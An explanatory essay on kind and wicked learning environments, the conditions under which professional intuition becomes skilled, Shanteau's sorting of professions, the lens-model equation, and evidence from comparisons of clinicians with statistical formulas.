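# Kind and wicked learning environments, and when expert judgment can be validated

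## Why experience makes some experts skilled and others only confident

The psychologist Robin Hogarth introduced the terms "kind" and "wicked" to describe learning environments. In a kind environment, people learn from cases that match the ones they will judge later, and they get accurate and plentiful feedback. In a wicked environment, feedback is missing, misleading or from the wrong cases, so people can draw false lessons from long experience. The terms belong to a wider body of research on expertise, which goes back to studies of chess masters in the 1940s and clinical psychologists in the 1950s. Researchers have had to explain why years of practice make some professionals very good at judgment, while others who are just as well trained and just as confident judge little better than beginners.

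Nurses are one of the best-known examples of experience producing skill. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein (2009) describe a study by Crandall and Getchell-Reiter, who interviewed nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit, the hospital ward for newborns who are premature or gravely ill. These nurses could identify babies who were developing life-threatening infections before the blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not explain how. By asking them about particular incidents, the researchers identified a range of cues, which are pieces of information available at the time of judgment. Some had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Later work confirmed the findings with nurses at a different hospital, and the cues went into a training programme for newcomers.

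Militello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, used the same kind of interview on a single disease, which gives a closer view of what such nurses learn. Necrotizing enterocolitis is an infection that kills part of the bowel, and 20% to 40% of the babies who get it die. Its early signs are a slightly larger girth, undigested feed left in the stomach, and a trace of blood in the stool. Any of these is likely to appear at some point in a baby's stay, and a nurse can nearly always explain one away on its own. Experienced nurses compared the signs with the baby's own chart and watched for combinations. They became alert when they saw one or two early signs from the gut. They usually went to a doctor or the charge nurse when they saw two or more together with signs of infection, such as a change in colour or activity, and they went at once if the abdomen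 was hard or discoloured. Nursing textbooks of the time often listed the same signs without distinguishing early ones from late ones.

Militello did not measure how often the nurses were right, though. Managers nominated the 14 nurses who counted as experts, and the nurses picked the incidents from memory. The interviewers asked first for an incident in which the nurse's suspicion had proved correct, then for false alarms and misses. Militello was also surprised to find few differences between the 14 and a group of five nurses with one to three years on the ward. Two years may be enough to learn the patterns, as she suggests, or interviews about remembered incidents may be too imprecise to detect a difference.

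In *Don't Blink! The Hazards of Confidence*, Kahneman (2011) describes helping to select candidates for officer training during his national service in the Israeli army in the 1950s. In one test, eight soldiers who did not know one another had to get themselves and a long log over a wall about six feet high. Neither the men nor the log could touch the wall, and the log could not touch the ground. When they failed, they started again. Kahneman and a colleague watched who took charge, who sulked after a rebuff and who gave up. The differences between the men seemed plain, and the two wrote firm predictions, such as that one man would be a star and another would never make it.

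Every few months the assessors compared their predictions with the evaluations of the commanders at the officer school. The predictions were only slightly better than blind guesses, which discouraged the assessors for a while. But when the next batch of candidates lifted the log, their true natures seemed as clear as ever. Kahneman and his colleague judged the new men the same way as before and felt almost as sure of their judgments. Kahneman called this the illusion of validity, a sense of insight into the individual case that persists even when people know that such insights have predicted almost nothing.

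### Two research traditions and how they came to agree

Klein, who led much of the early research on fire crews, belongs to a tradition called naturalistic decision making. Its members study what experienced people notice at work, usually under time pressure and with a lot at stake. Their inspiration came from research on chess. Adriaan de Groot found that grandmasters quickly identify the most promising moves, which mediocre players often do not consider at all, and William Chase and Herbert Simon later estimated that a master can recognise between 50,000 and 100,000 patterns of pieces on sight. In the 1980s Klein and two colleagues asked how commanders of fire crews choose a course of action when they have no time to compare several. The commanders usually came up with only one option, though the researchers had expected them to weigh two. They recognised the kind of fire they were facing,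 thought of a plausible action, and imagined carrying it out to see whether it would work. If it had a flaw, they adjusted it or, if they could not, moved on to the next most plausible action. Klein's group called this recognition-primed decision making.

Kahneman's tradition, heuristics and biases, is named for the mental shortcuts (heuristics) that people use in place of careful reasoning and the systematic errors (biases) that can follow. It goes back to the psychologist Paul Meehl, who in 1954 reviewed about 20 comparisons of human forecasts with simple statistical formulas and found the formulas more accurate in almost every one. Kahneman and Amos Tversky ran the tradition's first study in 1969. They asked expert methodologists and statisticians, two of whom had written statistics textbooks, how many cases a psychological experiment would need. The experts relied on intuition and gave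 wrong answers that broke rules they certainly knew.

The two groups also hold experts to different standards, which explains some of their disagreement. Researchers in Klein's tradition mostly let colleagues decide who is an expert. If firefighters say a blaze would not have spread so far under a certain captain, that captain counts as an expert. Researchers in Kahneman's tradition prefer to compare a professional with the best formula anyone can build from the same information. A clinician may outperform every novice and still do worse than the formula, so both groups can be right about the same clinician.

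Peer opinion is a flawed test of expertise. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, give the example of an astrologer who reasons consistently, even eloquently, about the stars and human behaviour, but whose predictions bear no relation to events. They therefore define expertise as knowledge of a particular domain, acquired through experience or training, that leads to superior performance the expert can reproduce. The performance must be reproducible because almost any outcome includes some luck, which evens out over a large sample.

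Kahneman and Klein worked on their joint article for several years and expected to disagree, but they ended up agreeing about most things. They still differed in what they enjoyed. Kahneman liked to see overconfident pseudo-experts get their comeuppance, and Klein liked stories of bureaucratic procedures that fail. Both accepted that some professional intuition is marvellous and some is worthless, and both thought that an outsider should tell them apart by examining the environment in which the professional learned. They could agree on this because they already shared an account of what intuition is.

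### Intuition as recognition, and what it requires

In 1992, Herbert Simon described intuition as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition." In his account, a cue in the situation gives the expert access to information in memory, and that information provides the answer. On this view, a nurse who sees that a baby is gravely ill is doing the same kind of thing as a person who sees that a friend is tired, or a small child who sees that an animal is a dog. The child can recognize a dog without being able to list the cues that distinguish dogs from cats.

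If intuition works this way, it depends on two conditions. First, the available cues must have a stable tie to outcomes, which Kahneman and Klein call the validity of the environment. When a case reminds a judge of earlier ones, the memory will point to the right answer only if cases that looked like this one tended to turn out alike. If they didn't, even a long career would have taught the judge nothing useful. Second, the judge must have had what Kahneman and Klein call an adequate opportunity to learn the environment. This means meeting enough cases, and finding out quickly and clearly enough how they ended, to learn which cues go with which outcomes. Without that opportunity, they write, a correct intuition could only be luck.

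A burning building very probably gives early signs that it is about to collapse, and a baby with an infection probably shows signs before the obvious symptoms. Stock prices are harder to predict, because if public information showed that a stock would rise, buyers would already have pushed the price up. Kahneman and Klein consider the future prices of individual stocks close to unpredictable. They say the same of long-range political events, based on Philip Tetlock's study of expert forecasters. They count poker as a regular environment even though it involves a lot of chance, because a good player learns to identify favourable bets and does better over many hands while losing plenty of single ones.

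Even in a regular environment, people may lack the opportunity to learn its patterns. Fires in skyscrapers obey the same physics as fires in houses, but a commander who has never faced one in a tower with unexpected damage to its heat shielding has had no chance to learn what it looks like. Kahneman thinks anesthesiologists have a better chance of developing sound intuitions than radiologists, although both work on the same human body, because anesthesiologists discover their mistakes faster and more reliably. The amount of practice people need also varies a great deal. A child learns to tell dogs from cats after rather few examples. Chess mastery is usually said to take around 10,000 hours, though Larrick and Feiler note that some players have become grandmasters in 3,000.

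The army assessors are a useful test of this reasoning because they received repeated feedback from the officer school but lacked regularity, at least in the signs they watched. Who led during an hour on an obstacle field depended partly on who happened to be standing near the wall. Candidates' behavior there had very little to do with their later performance in training or combat, so more reports from the school could not have taught the assessors to predict one from the other.

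Kahneman and Klein treat both conditions as necessary. They add that where both hold, people with enough talent will eventually become skilled, so some individuals may not. *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2009) cites a study of blackjack dealers who saw thousands of hands every working week but judged the frequency of certain hands no better than lay people, apparently because they had no motive to pay attention. A worse possibility is that the judge learns a misleading regularity, as in Hogarth's example of a physician who spread the typhoid he was predicting.

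### Why confidence cannot stand in for either condition

Kahneman and Klein reject experts' confidence as a guide to their accuracy because people feel sure of a judgment when the evidence fits into a coherent story that comes easily to mind, and such a story can still be wrong. Observations that merely repeat one another fit together perfectly, so a judge with redundant, flimsy evidence can feel surer than one with rich evidence that conflicts. Everything the assessors learned about a soldier at the wall came from the same hour and the same exercise, so it is not surprising that their observations fit together.

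A sound intuition also feels no different from an unsound one, as a well-known puzzle shows on a small scale. Someone pays $1.10 for a bat and a ball. The bat's price is $1 higher than the ball's, and the puzzle is to work out the price of the ball. Nearly everyone thinks at once of ten cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is five cents. Checking takes seconds, yet about half the students tested at MIT, Princeton and Harvard gave the wrong answer, as did around 90% at somewhat less selective universities. The wrong answer comes to mind as effortlessly as a right one, so the ease of an answer doesn't show whether it came from practice or a shortcut.

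One such shortcut is to answer an easier question than the one asked. When people are told that a student called Julie read fluently at the age of four and are asked to guess her grades at the end of university, most choose grades about as impressive as her early reading. They rate her precocity and convert that rating into a grade, although early reading is only weakly related to university grades. Similarly, the army assessors rated how a man had led at the wall when they were supposed to predict how he would lead in training and in combat.

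Some experts do know their limits. Klein observes that weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists typically decline to give opinions on matters outside their competence. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to the conditions of those jobs, which have standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error. People who work in them have had their confidence corrected many times. An engineer's doubts are therefore probably worth heeding, but an outsider can know that only by examining the environment in which the engineer learned. Across people in general, confidence is only loosely related to accuracy. Larrick and Feiler report that predictions made with 90% confidence typically come true about 70% of the time.

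### Shanteau's lists of professions

Seventeen years before the joint article, Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, tried to explain why researchers disagreed so sharply about experts. He noticed that decision researchers had mainly studied experts on human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive scientists had mainly studied experts in static subjects, such as physics. Each group had drawn sound conclusions from its own sample and then generalised too far. Shanteau's theory of competence had five components: knowledge of the domain, certain psychological traits, cognitive skills, good decision strategies, and a task with suitable characteristics, which he thought researchers had neglected.

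He used the evidence then available to sort professions by how well their experienced members performed. The good performers were livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts. The poor performers were stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. He then looked for features of the work that distinguished the two groups.

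| Experts tend to do well where | Experts tend to do badly where |
|---|---|
| the thing they judge holds still | the thing they judge changes |
| decisions concern objects | decisions concern human behaviour |
| experts agree about what they are looking at | experts disagree about what they are looking at |
| problems are more predictable | problems are less predictable |
| people expect some errors | people expect few errors |
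| the task repeats itself | each task is unique |
| feedback is available | feedback is unavailable |
| objective analysis is available | only subjective analysis is possible |
| the problem breaks into parts | the problem does not break into parts |
| decision aids are common | decision aids are rare |

Kahneman and Klein recognise their own conditions in the table's rows on predictability, experience and feedback. The other rows are harder to interpret. The features tend to occur together, and about twenty professions are too few to show which of them matter. Some features may be results of expertise as much as causes, because the members of a field come to agree and acquire decision aids after somebody has worked out how the things they study behave. The top row looks doubtful as a requirement, because test pilots and Klein's fire commanders deal with situations that change by the second.

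Sorting experts by job title is imprecise. Bolger (1995), in *Cognitive expertise research and knowledge engineering*, describes an experiment co-authored by Shanteau in which expert soil judges paid attention to materials that were irrelevant to the classification they were making. Soil judges are on the good list, and they can easily obtain objective soil analyses, which should have given them ample opportunity to correct the habit. Bolger guesses that the same materials matter in other tasks soil judges often perform. Insurance analysts are also on the good list, yet Bolger gives life insurance underwriting as an example of work without usable feedback, because claims usually come in many years after the decision. Shanteau's analysts may have been doing some other kind of insurance work.

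### One profession, several tasks

The three professions on both of Shanteau's lists are nurses, physicians and auditors. Their members showed expertise in some of their activities and little or none in others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and believe it is the rule in professional life.

Auditors may judge "hard" data such as accounts receivable well but do much worse with "soft" data such as indications of fraud. Skill may also vary within a single judgment. In *Experience Effects in Auditing*, Bonner (1990) argues that a judgment has several components, including the selection of cues, and that task-specific knowledge may help an experienced auditor more with some components than with others. Physicians diagnose familiar diseases with skill but occasionally meet one that is entirely new to them. The neonatal studies suggest that nurses judge sick babies' condition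 well, but Bolger lists registered nurses among the professionals whom other researchers have found using too little of the available information, or the wrong information. Even weather forecasters, often cited as examples of good judgment, predict temperature and rain more successfully than hail.

The same person, with the same training and in the same office, can face tasks that differ in both regularity and opportunity to learn. Whether to trust an auditor's judgment therefore has to be assessed for each task, rather than for auditors in general.

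A financial analyst can have good grounds for judgment on one task and almost none on a closely related one. An analyst who values a company's stock has many cues, including current and projected earnings, research spending, market growth and the strength of competitors. Larrick and Feiler add that a simple rule comes close to the best answer, which is to find the price at which the company's price-to-earnings ratio matches the current market ratio. Analysts tend to converge on a figure. But when asked whether the stock will go up, the same analyst has almost nothing to go on, because the price already reflects what everyone knows. Convergence may be weak evidence that a valuation is right, since the analysts could all be wrong together. Sport provides a firmer example because predictions can be checked against results. Experts can set point spreads (predicted margins of victory) that correspond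 well to the actual margins over many games, but they cannot predict which teams will beat the spread.

Kahneman uses this unevenness in skill to explain part of the illusion of validity. Analysts, psychotherapists and intelligence officers know a great deal about a particular company, patient or conflict, and they get ample confirmation that they do some tasks well, mostly short-term ones. They get no signal when they move from those tasks to long-term predictions, where feedback is late, sparse and ambiguous, so they carry their confidence over to those predictions.

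A firm that advised very wealthy clients gave Kahneman the investment results of about 25 advisers over eight years. He ranked the advisers for each year and calculated the correlation between the rankings for each of the 28 pairs of years. If some advisers were more skilled than others, the same ones should have ranked near the top year after year. The average correlation was .01, which meant the firm had been paying bonuses for luck. When Kahneman told the directors this over dinner, they did not dispute it and seemed untroubled.

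A correlation of zero shows only that the advisers did not differ reliably from one another. It would also be near zero if they were all equally skilled. Larrick and Feiler describe a similar case in American football, where teams pick new players from the college leagues each year. Any team's scouting staff can predict better than a group of novices, but no team consistently predicts better than the others, because all of them have invested heavily in the same expertise. Kahneman also compares fund managers with the market as a whole, and at least two out of three mutual funds do worse than the market in any given year. Whether a record shows skill depends on whether the experts are compared with one another, with novices or with a market average.

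### Whether skill can develop, and whether anyone can tell

Outcome feedback means learning what happened in a case after judging it. For example, a forecaster who predicts rain for Tuesday finds out on Tuesday whether it rained.

In *How good is our diagnostic intuition?*, Hoops, Fackler and colleagues (2020) studied clinicians who treat critically ill children. When the clinicians ordered a blood culture for a suspected infection, they had to predict whether it would come back positive. Of 135 cultures, 15% did. This figure is the base rate, meaning how often an outcome occurs in the whole class of similar cases. A person who predicted "negative" every time would have been right in 85% of cases without examining any of the children, so a high score alone is little evidence of skill.

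A forecaster is well calibrated if her stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, it rains on 70% of the days to which she gives a 70% chance of rain. Murphy and Winkler checked American weather forecasters in the 1970s and found that they came very close to this standard. When the forecasters gave rain a 90% chance, it rained 90% of the time.

Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't, and a judge can be well calibrated without it. Suppose it rains in a town on 30 days out of 100. A forecaster who announces a 30% chance every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts are useless. A colleague says 60% on 40 of those days, and it rains on 24 of them. She says 10% on the other 60, and it rains on 6. She is just as well calibrated, and people can use her forecasts to decide when to carry an umbrella.

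All of these measures require a record of judgments and outcomes that someone other than the judge can inspect. This requirement is separate from the two conditions for skill, although people often confuse them. Bolger lists the obstacles to acquiring expertise, such as low predictability, separately from the obstacles to determining whether a person has it, such as the absence of any relevant standard. Whether skill can develop depends on what the judge can see, whereas validating it means using evidence that outsiders can see to show that the judge's decisions beat a stated baseline.

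People can be skilled even when there is no record for an outsider to check. Kahneman thinks most people are probably expert at guessing a spouse's mood from one word on the telephone. They have had years of practice with prompt and sometimes forceful feedback, but nobody has recorded their guesses. A nurse's hunches are similarly hard to check unless someone writes each one down before the test result arrives, as the clinicians in the study by Hoops and colleagues had to do.

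Stock pickers' records, by contrast, are easy to check because prices are public, exact and dated. Researchers have used those records to show that skill at stock picking is rare. The army also kept good enough records to show that its assessors had almost no skill. People whose decisions are easy to check are therefore not necessarily good at making them.

In some fields, neither the expert nor anyone else finds out for certain whether a judgment was right. A clinical psychologist, for example, may never learn for certain whether a patient had the diagnosed condition. Wright and colleagues advise asking, before collecting probabilities from an expert, whether the expert has had the chance to learn from feedback, how long that feedback takes to arrive, and whether any external standard exists for checking the answers. Without such a standard, one can check only coherence, which means that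 the probabilities obey the rules of arithmetic and add up to one where they should. Coherent probabilities can still be wrong. Wright and colleagues compare coherence to a metre rule that is really 99 centimetres long, which gives consistent but inaccurate measurements.

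## Regularity: how far the available information can predict the outcome

A judge can learn to predict outcomes only if her environment is regular, meaning that the available cues are related to outcomes in a stable way. A regular environment can still be uncertain. Poker is regular although a good bet often loses, and Kahneman and Klein also consider warfare regular, since the best moves reliably raise the chance of success without guaranteeing it.

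Outcomes here include the results of possible actions as well as events that would happen anyway. A fire commander's environment is regular if the same action tends to work in buildings that look alike, even if he could not predict how the fire would spread if left alone.

Regularity is also different from ease. The Remote Associates Test, which psychologists use to measure creativity, gives people three words and asks for a fourth that goes with all of them. Few people can quickly find the word for "dive", "light" and "rocket", but nearly everyone accepts "sky" on hearing it. The problem is hard but perfectly regular, because people share the same associations. Guessing a coin toss is easy, but the outcome is irregular, so practice cannot improve the guesses.

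### The lens model

Researchers usually measure regularity with a method based on the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik set out in the early 1950s. In this model, a judge cannot see the outcome directly, so she infers it from cues, which act as the lens. In 1964 Kenneth Hammond and two colleagues expressed the model as an equation, and Ledyard Tucker rewrote it in the form researchers still use.

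Take an admissions officer who predicts students' university grades from a test score, their school grades and a rating by a teacher. A researcher fits two formulas to her cases. One predicts the grades the students really got, by multiplying each cue by a weight and adding up the results. The other uses the same cues to predict the officer's forecasts, so its weights describe how she uses the cues. In both, the researcher chooses the weights that leave the smallest errors. Then he compares the formulas with each other, with the grades and with the forecasts, using correlations. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of figures rise and fall together, with 0 meaning that they are unrelated. The equation, as Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, present it, is:

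r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1−R_e²)·√(1−R_s²)

- r_a is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between her forecasts and the outcomes.
- R_e is the correlation between the outcomes and the predictions of the formula fitted to them. It measures how well the best weighted sum of the cues can predict, which makes it the equation's measure of regularity.
- R_s is the correlation between the judge's forecasts and the predictions of the formula fitted to her. It is high if she uses the cues in the same way from case to case, so researchers treat it as her consistency.
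- G is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. It is high if she gives the cues roughly the weights they deserve.
- C is the correlation between the errors of the two formulas. It is above zero if the judge knows something useful that neither formula contains, such as a cue missing from the list or a combination of cues that a simple sum cannot express.

The two square roots measure how much each formula leaves unexplained, and so how much room there is for C to matter.

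Suppose that R_e and R_s are both 0.8, G is 0.9 and C is zero. The second half of the equation is then zero, and the officer's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.58. If she applied her own weights in exactly the same way to every applicant, R_s would be 1 and her accuracy would rise to 0.72, without her learning anything new about students. If forecasts and grades both follow bell curves, an accuracy of 0.58 means that when she compares two students picked at random, the one she rates higher will do better about 70% of the time, compared with about 76% at an accuracy of 0.72.

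If the same officer worked in an irregular environment, with R_e at 0.3, her accuracy would fall to about 0.22. Perfect consistency would raise it to 0.27, and adding perfect weights would raise it to 0.30, the maximum R_e allows. For this reason, Larrick and Feiler describe R_e as a limit on every judge. At 0.30 she would pick the better of two students about 60% of the time, compared with 57% at 0.22. An irregular environment therefore makes skill hard to acquire and also leaves a skilled person very little room to outperform others.

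This limit assumes that C is zero. If the officer in the irregular environment has some knowledge that the formulas leave out, giving a C of 0.2, and her consistency is still 0.8, her accuracy rises from 0.22 to 0.33. That is higher than any weighted sum of the listed cues could reach. The same knowledge would add only 0.07 in the regular environment, where the listed cues already explain most of what happens.

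### Experts against formulas

Researchers began comparing professionals with formulas long before they had this equation. The earliest comparison that Grove and Meehl knew of, cited in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996), dates from 1928. From the records of 3,000 offenders paroled from Illinois prisons, the sociologist Burgess listed 21 facts about each offender, such as age and number of previous offences, and counted how many of those facts experts considered favourable. Three prison psychiatrists who made their own predictions were slightly better than the count at predicting success on parole but much worse at predicting failure, and they left a sizable share of the cases undecided.

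In a 1943 study, counsellors predicted the grades of new college students, and their predictions were compared with those of a formula that used a test score and the school record. The counsellors had both of these figures, along with personality and interest inventories, an eight-page form and an interview with each student. They did about as well as the formula for women and worse for men. Wittman's 1941 study of electroshock treatment for schizophrenia used a scale that combined 30 items, many of them impressions that psychiatrists routinely form, such as whether a patient had an "anal-erotic" character. The scale identified 90% of the patients who went on to recover fully, against 52% for the psychiatric staff, and 85% of those who did not improve, against 49%. It depended on human observers for its cues but combined them better than they did.

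Grove and Meehl say that the formula did at least as well as the professionals in every study in Meehl's 1954 review, including one that Meehl had at first counted in the clinicians' favor because its statistics were inflated.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) later collected a much larger set of 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Grove and Meehl, who summarised the work before its full publication, counted one method as clearly better if the gap was about as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. Formulas were clearly better in 64 studies, clinicians were clearly better in 8, and the two were roughly equal in the other 64. (Kahneman and Klein give 63, 8 and 65.) In most of the studies the clinicians had all of the formula's information and more, and the formula never had more than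 the clinicians. The clinicians' experience made little or no difference. The eight studies in which clinicians did better had no evident feature in common, so Grove and Meehl attributed these results to chance and to the clinicians' extra information.

This is strong evidence about the tasks in the sample, but Grove and colleagues left out studies of non-human outcomes such as weather and horse races, two areas where researchers have found experts to be well calibrated. The sample therefore leans towards predictions of human behaviour. Several of the professions on Shanteau's list of poor performers make predictions of this kind.

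### A formula that beats the person it copies

Most of these formulas had an advantage over the professionals because statisticians had fitted them to known outcomes. Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, removed that advantage. He used the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists on 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics. The psychologists saw only each patient's scores on a personality questionnaire, the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, and rated how likely the patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. Goldberg fitted a formula to each psychologist's ratings, without using the patients' diagnoses, and then compared both the ratings and the formula's predictions with the diagnoses.

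The typical psychologist had an accuracy of 0.28 and the typical formula 0.31. The formulas also tended to do better than the psychologists they copied when Goldberg built them from a small set of patients and tested them on new ones. Researchers use the term "bootstrapping" for replacing experts with formulas that copy their judgments.

Goldberg's averages fit the lens equation well enough to show why the formulas were more accurate than the psychologists. Regularity was 0.46, G was 0.68, consistency was 0.77 and C was 0.08. The first half of the equation then gives 0.24 and the second half 0.05, and their sum matches the psychologists' actual accuracy to within rounding. A formula copied from a psychologist has perfect consistency, so the first half rises to 0.31. It loses the 0.05 because it contains only what a weighted sum can express. The psychologists knew something that their formulas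 missed, but their inconsistency lowered their accuracy slightly more than that knowledge raised it. Goldberg suggests boredom, tiredness and distraction, among other causes, for the inconsistency.

Averaging several people's judgments also removes inconsistency, because their random errors tend to cancel out. The average rating of all 29 psychologists had an accuracy of 0.35, this time slightly better than the 0.33 of the formula modeled on it. The best individual psychologist scored 0.39. A simple sum that added three of the questionnaire's scales and subtracted two others scored 0.44, close to the maximum of 0.46 for any weighted sum.

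An accuracy of 0.28, where 1 is perfect, is about 60% of what the best weighted sum could achieve with the same questionnaire. Other clinicians had diagnosed these patients as clearly psychotic or clearly neurotic, so doubtful cases would probably have been harder for everyone.

### What five decades of lens studies found

In a 2007 analysis, Karelaia and Hogarth gathered lens-model results from 78 papers covering 259 tasks and almost 320,000 judgments. The average accuracy was 0.55 and the average regularity was 0.79. Replacing the judges with formulas fitted to their own judgments would have raised the average accuracy to 0.64. The published version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), uses a slightly different sample of 249 tasks from 86 papers and reaches the same main conclusions.

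Across the tasks, regularity had a correlation of 0.40 with accuracy, compared with 0.52 for consistency and 0.77 for G. Regularity could still set a limit on accuracy. Most of the tasks were fairly regular, so the limit was high, and how close people came to it depended on how they used the cues. About four-fifths of the tasks were laboratory experiments in which the researchers chose the level of regularity, so their average regularity is weak evidence of how regular professional work is.

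Karelaia and Hogarth also sorted the tasks by the expertise of the people who did them.

| Judges | Tasks | Regularity (R_e) | Match of weights (G) | Consistency (R_s) | Knowledge outside the formulas (C) | Accuracy (r_a) | Gain from replacing judges by their own formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 200 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| Some training | 29 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.09 | 0.59 | 0.05 |
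| Experts | 27 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.01 |

The experts were no more accurate than the novices, but the two groups were mostly doing different tasks, and many of the novices' tasks were artificial problems with two or three cues. The experts' C of 0.17 suggests that they were using cues or patterns that the researchers had not put into the formulas, and it made them almost as accurate as their own perfectly consistent copies. Some of the difference in C between experts and novices is an artefact, because Karelaia and Hogarth assumed a C of zero for many experiments that did not report one. They also found no effect of expertise on accuracy after adjusting for regularity and C. That adjustment seems too severe, because knowledge that the formulas lack may be what an expert has to offer.

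### Why formulas win at both extremes

Kahneman and Klein conclude that formulas clearly outperform people under two very different conditions, one of which is very low regularity. People find weak cues hard to notice and apply them inconsistently when they do notice them. A statistical analysis can find such cues, and a formula will then apply them consistently and stay slightly better than chance. Kahneman and Klein's example is personal lending, where few borrowers default, so it is hard to pick out those who will. Lenders have largely replaced loan officers with formulas based on objective data, which they believe has made decisions faster, cheaper and fairer.

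The other condition is very high regularity. People in a highly predictable environment get almost everything right, and their few errors come from lapses of attention, which machines do not have. Automatic trains at airports run in this kind of environment.

The lens equation does not fit neatly with the account of low regularity. In the worked example, perfect consistency added 0.14 to the officer's accuracy when R_e was 0.8 but only 0.05 when it was 0.3. Both are improvements of a quarter, so inconsistency reduces a judge's accuracy by the same proportion in either environment, but by less in absolute terms where the outcome is less predictable. Karelaia and Hogarth also found in their data that, other things being equal, the advantage of bootstrapping grew with regularity. Formulas can therefore have a special advantage in irregular environments only if people use the cues worse there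 than elsewhere.

Across all the tasks, neither consistency nor G had a noticeable relation to regularity. In the field studies, which are closer to what Kahneman and Klein had in mind, consistency rose with regularity (a correlation of 0.52 over 45 tasks), but G still showed no significant relation. These results give some support to the claim that professionals become erratic when their environment is noisy, and less to the claim that they fail to give weak cues the right weight.

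Experts can do worse than a formula without being foolish. Kahneman and Klein point out that the formulas in these studies were often wrong too, though less often than the clinicians. The studies contain no clear case of clinicians overlooking a highly reliable cue that a formula found and used. Kahneman and Klein expect people to find simple, reliable cues where they exist, given enough experience and rapid feedback that does not mislead.

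Building a formula also requires a trustworthy list of cues, a reliable measure of the outcome and a body of similar cases. The decision must be worth the expense, and conditions must change slowly enough that the formula doesn't soon become obsolete. Bank lending meets all these conditions, but a fire commander's decisions outside an unusual building meet hardly any of them, so comparing the commander with the best possible formula has little practical meaning.

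### Where experts gain most over novices

If formulas do best at the extremes, experts might stand out somewhere in between. Spence and Brucks (1997) made a related prediction in *The moderating effects of problem characteristics on experts' and novices' judgments*. They argued that the gap between experts and novices should be widest when a problem is moderately structured, meaning that its relevant information and method of solution are partly laid out at the start. When a problem has a great deal of structure, a novice can follow it, and when it has almost none, the expert has nothing to work from either.

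Spence and Brucks gave experts and novices a complex, moderately unstructured problem. The experts asked for fewer pieces of information than the novices but chose more revealing ones, and they evaluated non-numerical information more consistently. Their judgments were more accurate and closer to one another. When Spence and Brucks added structure to the problem, the experts' advantage shrank, as predicted, which supports one side of the curve. The paper's summary reports no matching result for less structured problems, so the evidence for a fall on that side is weaker.

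Larrick and Feiler describe a medical experiment that fits the same side of the curve. Kulatunga-Moruzi and two colleagues gave doctors a photograph of a skin disease, a written list of the features visible in the photograph, or the list followed by the photograph. All the listed features were present, but only some mattered for the diagnosis. Junior doctors did better if they read the list before seeing the photograph. Family doctors and dermatologists did worse with the list, whether they had it alone or before the photograph. Apparently, their own way of looking at skin led them to the features that mattered, and the list disrupted it.

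The lens studies show a similar pattern. Among tasks with more than three cues, average accuracy was 0.62 when judges had to work out the cues themselves and 0.46 when researchers supplied them. The tasks and the people differed between the two groups, so this comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment. Still, much of an expert's skill may lie in finding the cues, and a study that supplies them as a list of numbers doesn't measure that skill.

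Structure is different from regularity. Roulette is perfectly structured, with clear rules and a fixed set of bets, but past spins of a fair wheel don't help predict the next one. Spence and Brucks's result concerns structure, meaning how much help a problem gives the person solving it, so it doesn't show that experts do best when outcomes are moderately predictable.

### Unpredictable from which cues, and by what method?

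One can object that regularity is not a property of an environment, because R_e measures how well a weighted sum of particular cues predicts an outcome. Adding a good cue, or using a formula that can express interactions between cues, raises R_e even though the environment hasn't changed. On this view, calling an outcome unpredictable only describes the limits of the predictors tried so far.

The objection is largely right, and some of the evidence already described supports it. The 29 psychologists and the experts in the lens studies both had some accuracy that the formulas could not account for. The neonatal nurses were using signs of infection that had not yet appeared in the medical literature, so a researcher who measured regularity from the published signs alone would have missed whatever the unpublished ones could predict.

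Baseball scouts and managers had every opportunity to learn which players would succeed. Yet they were often insensitive to important variables and too impressed by a player's appearance, according to Kahneman and Klein, who cite Michael Lewis's book *Moneyball*. Larrick and Feiler add that professional teams overvalued speed compared with power and patience at bat until statistical analysis of the game changed their minds. The information had been available all along, so the scouts' errors did not mean that talent was unpredictable. The case also counts against Kahneman and Klein's confidence that experienced people will find whatever simple, reliable cues exist.

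How much a more complex method can gain from the same cues is less clear. After Grove and Meehl excluded one very large study from the 136, formulas that let one cue alter the effect of another did only about two percentage points better, relative to clinicians, than formulas that did not. This suggests that adding new cues helps more than changing how the same cues are combined. But all of these studies predate the mid-1990s, and few gave a formula the kind of raw data that a modern machine-learning system can use, such as thousands of scans or recordings. A small gain from combining a few test scores in more complex ways is poor evidence of what such a system could find.

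If any person or formula reliably predicts an outcome in new cases, the environment is at least that regular, but universal failure does not prove it irregular, because everyone may have been using the wrong cues. Kahneman and Klein argue that stocks are unpredictable because prices already reflect public information. This is a better argument than repeated failure, though it does not cover a trader who has been told of a merger in advance. Their view that long-range politics is unpredictable relies more on experts' past failures, so it is easier to overturn.

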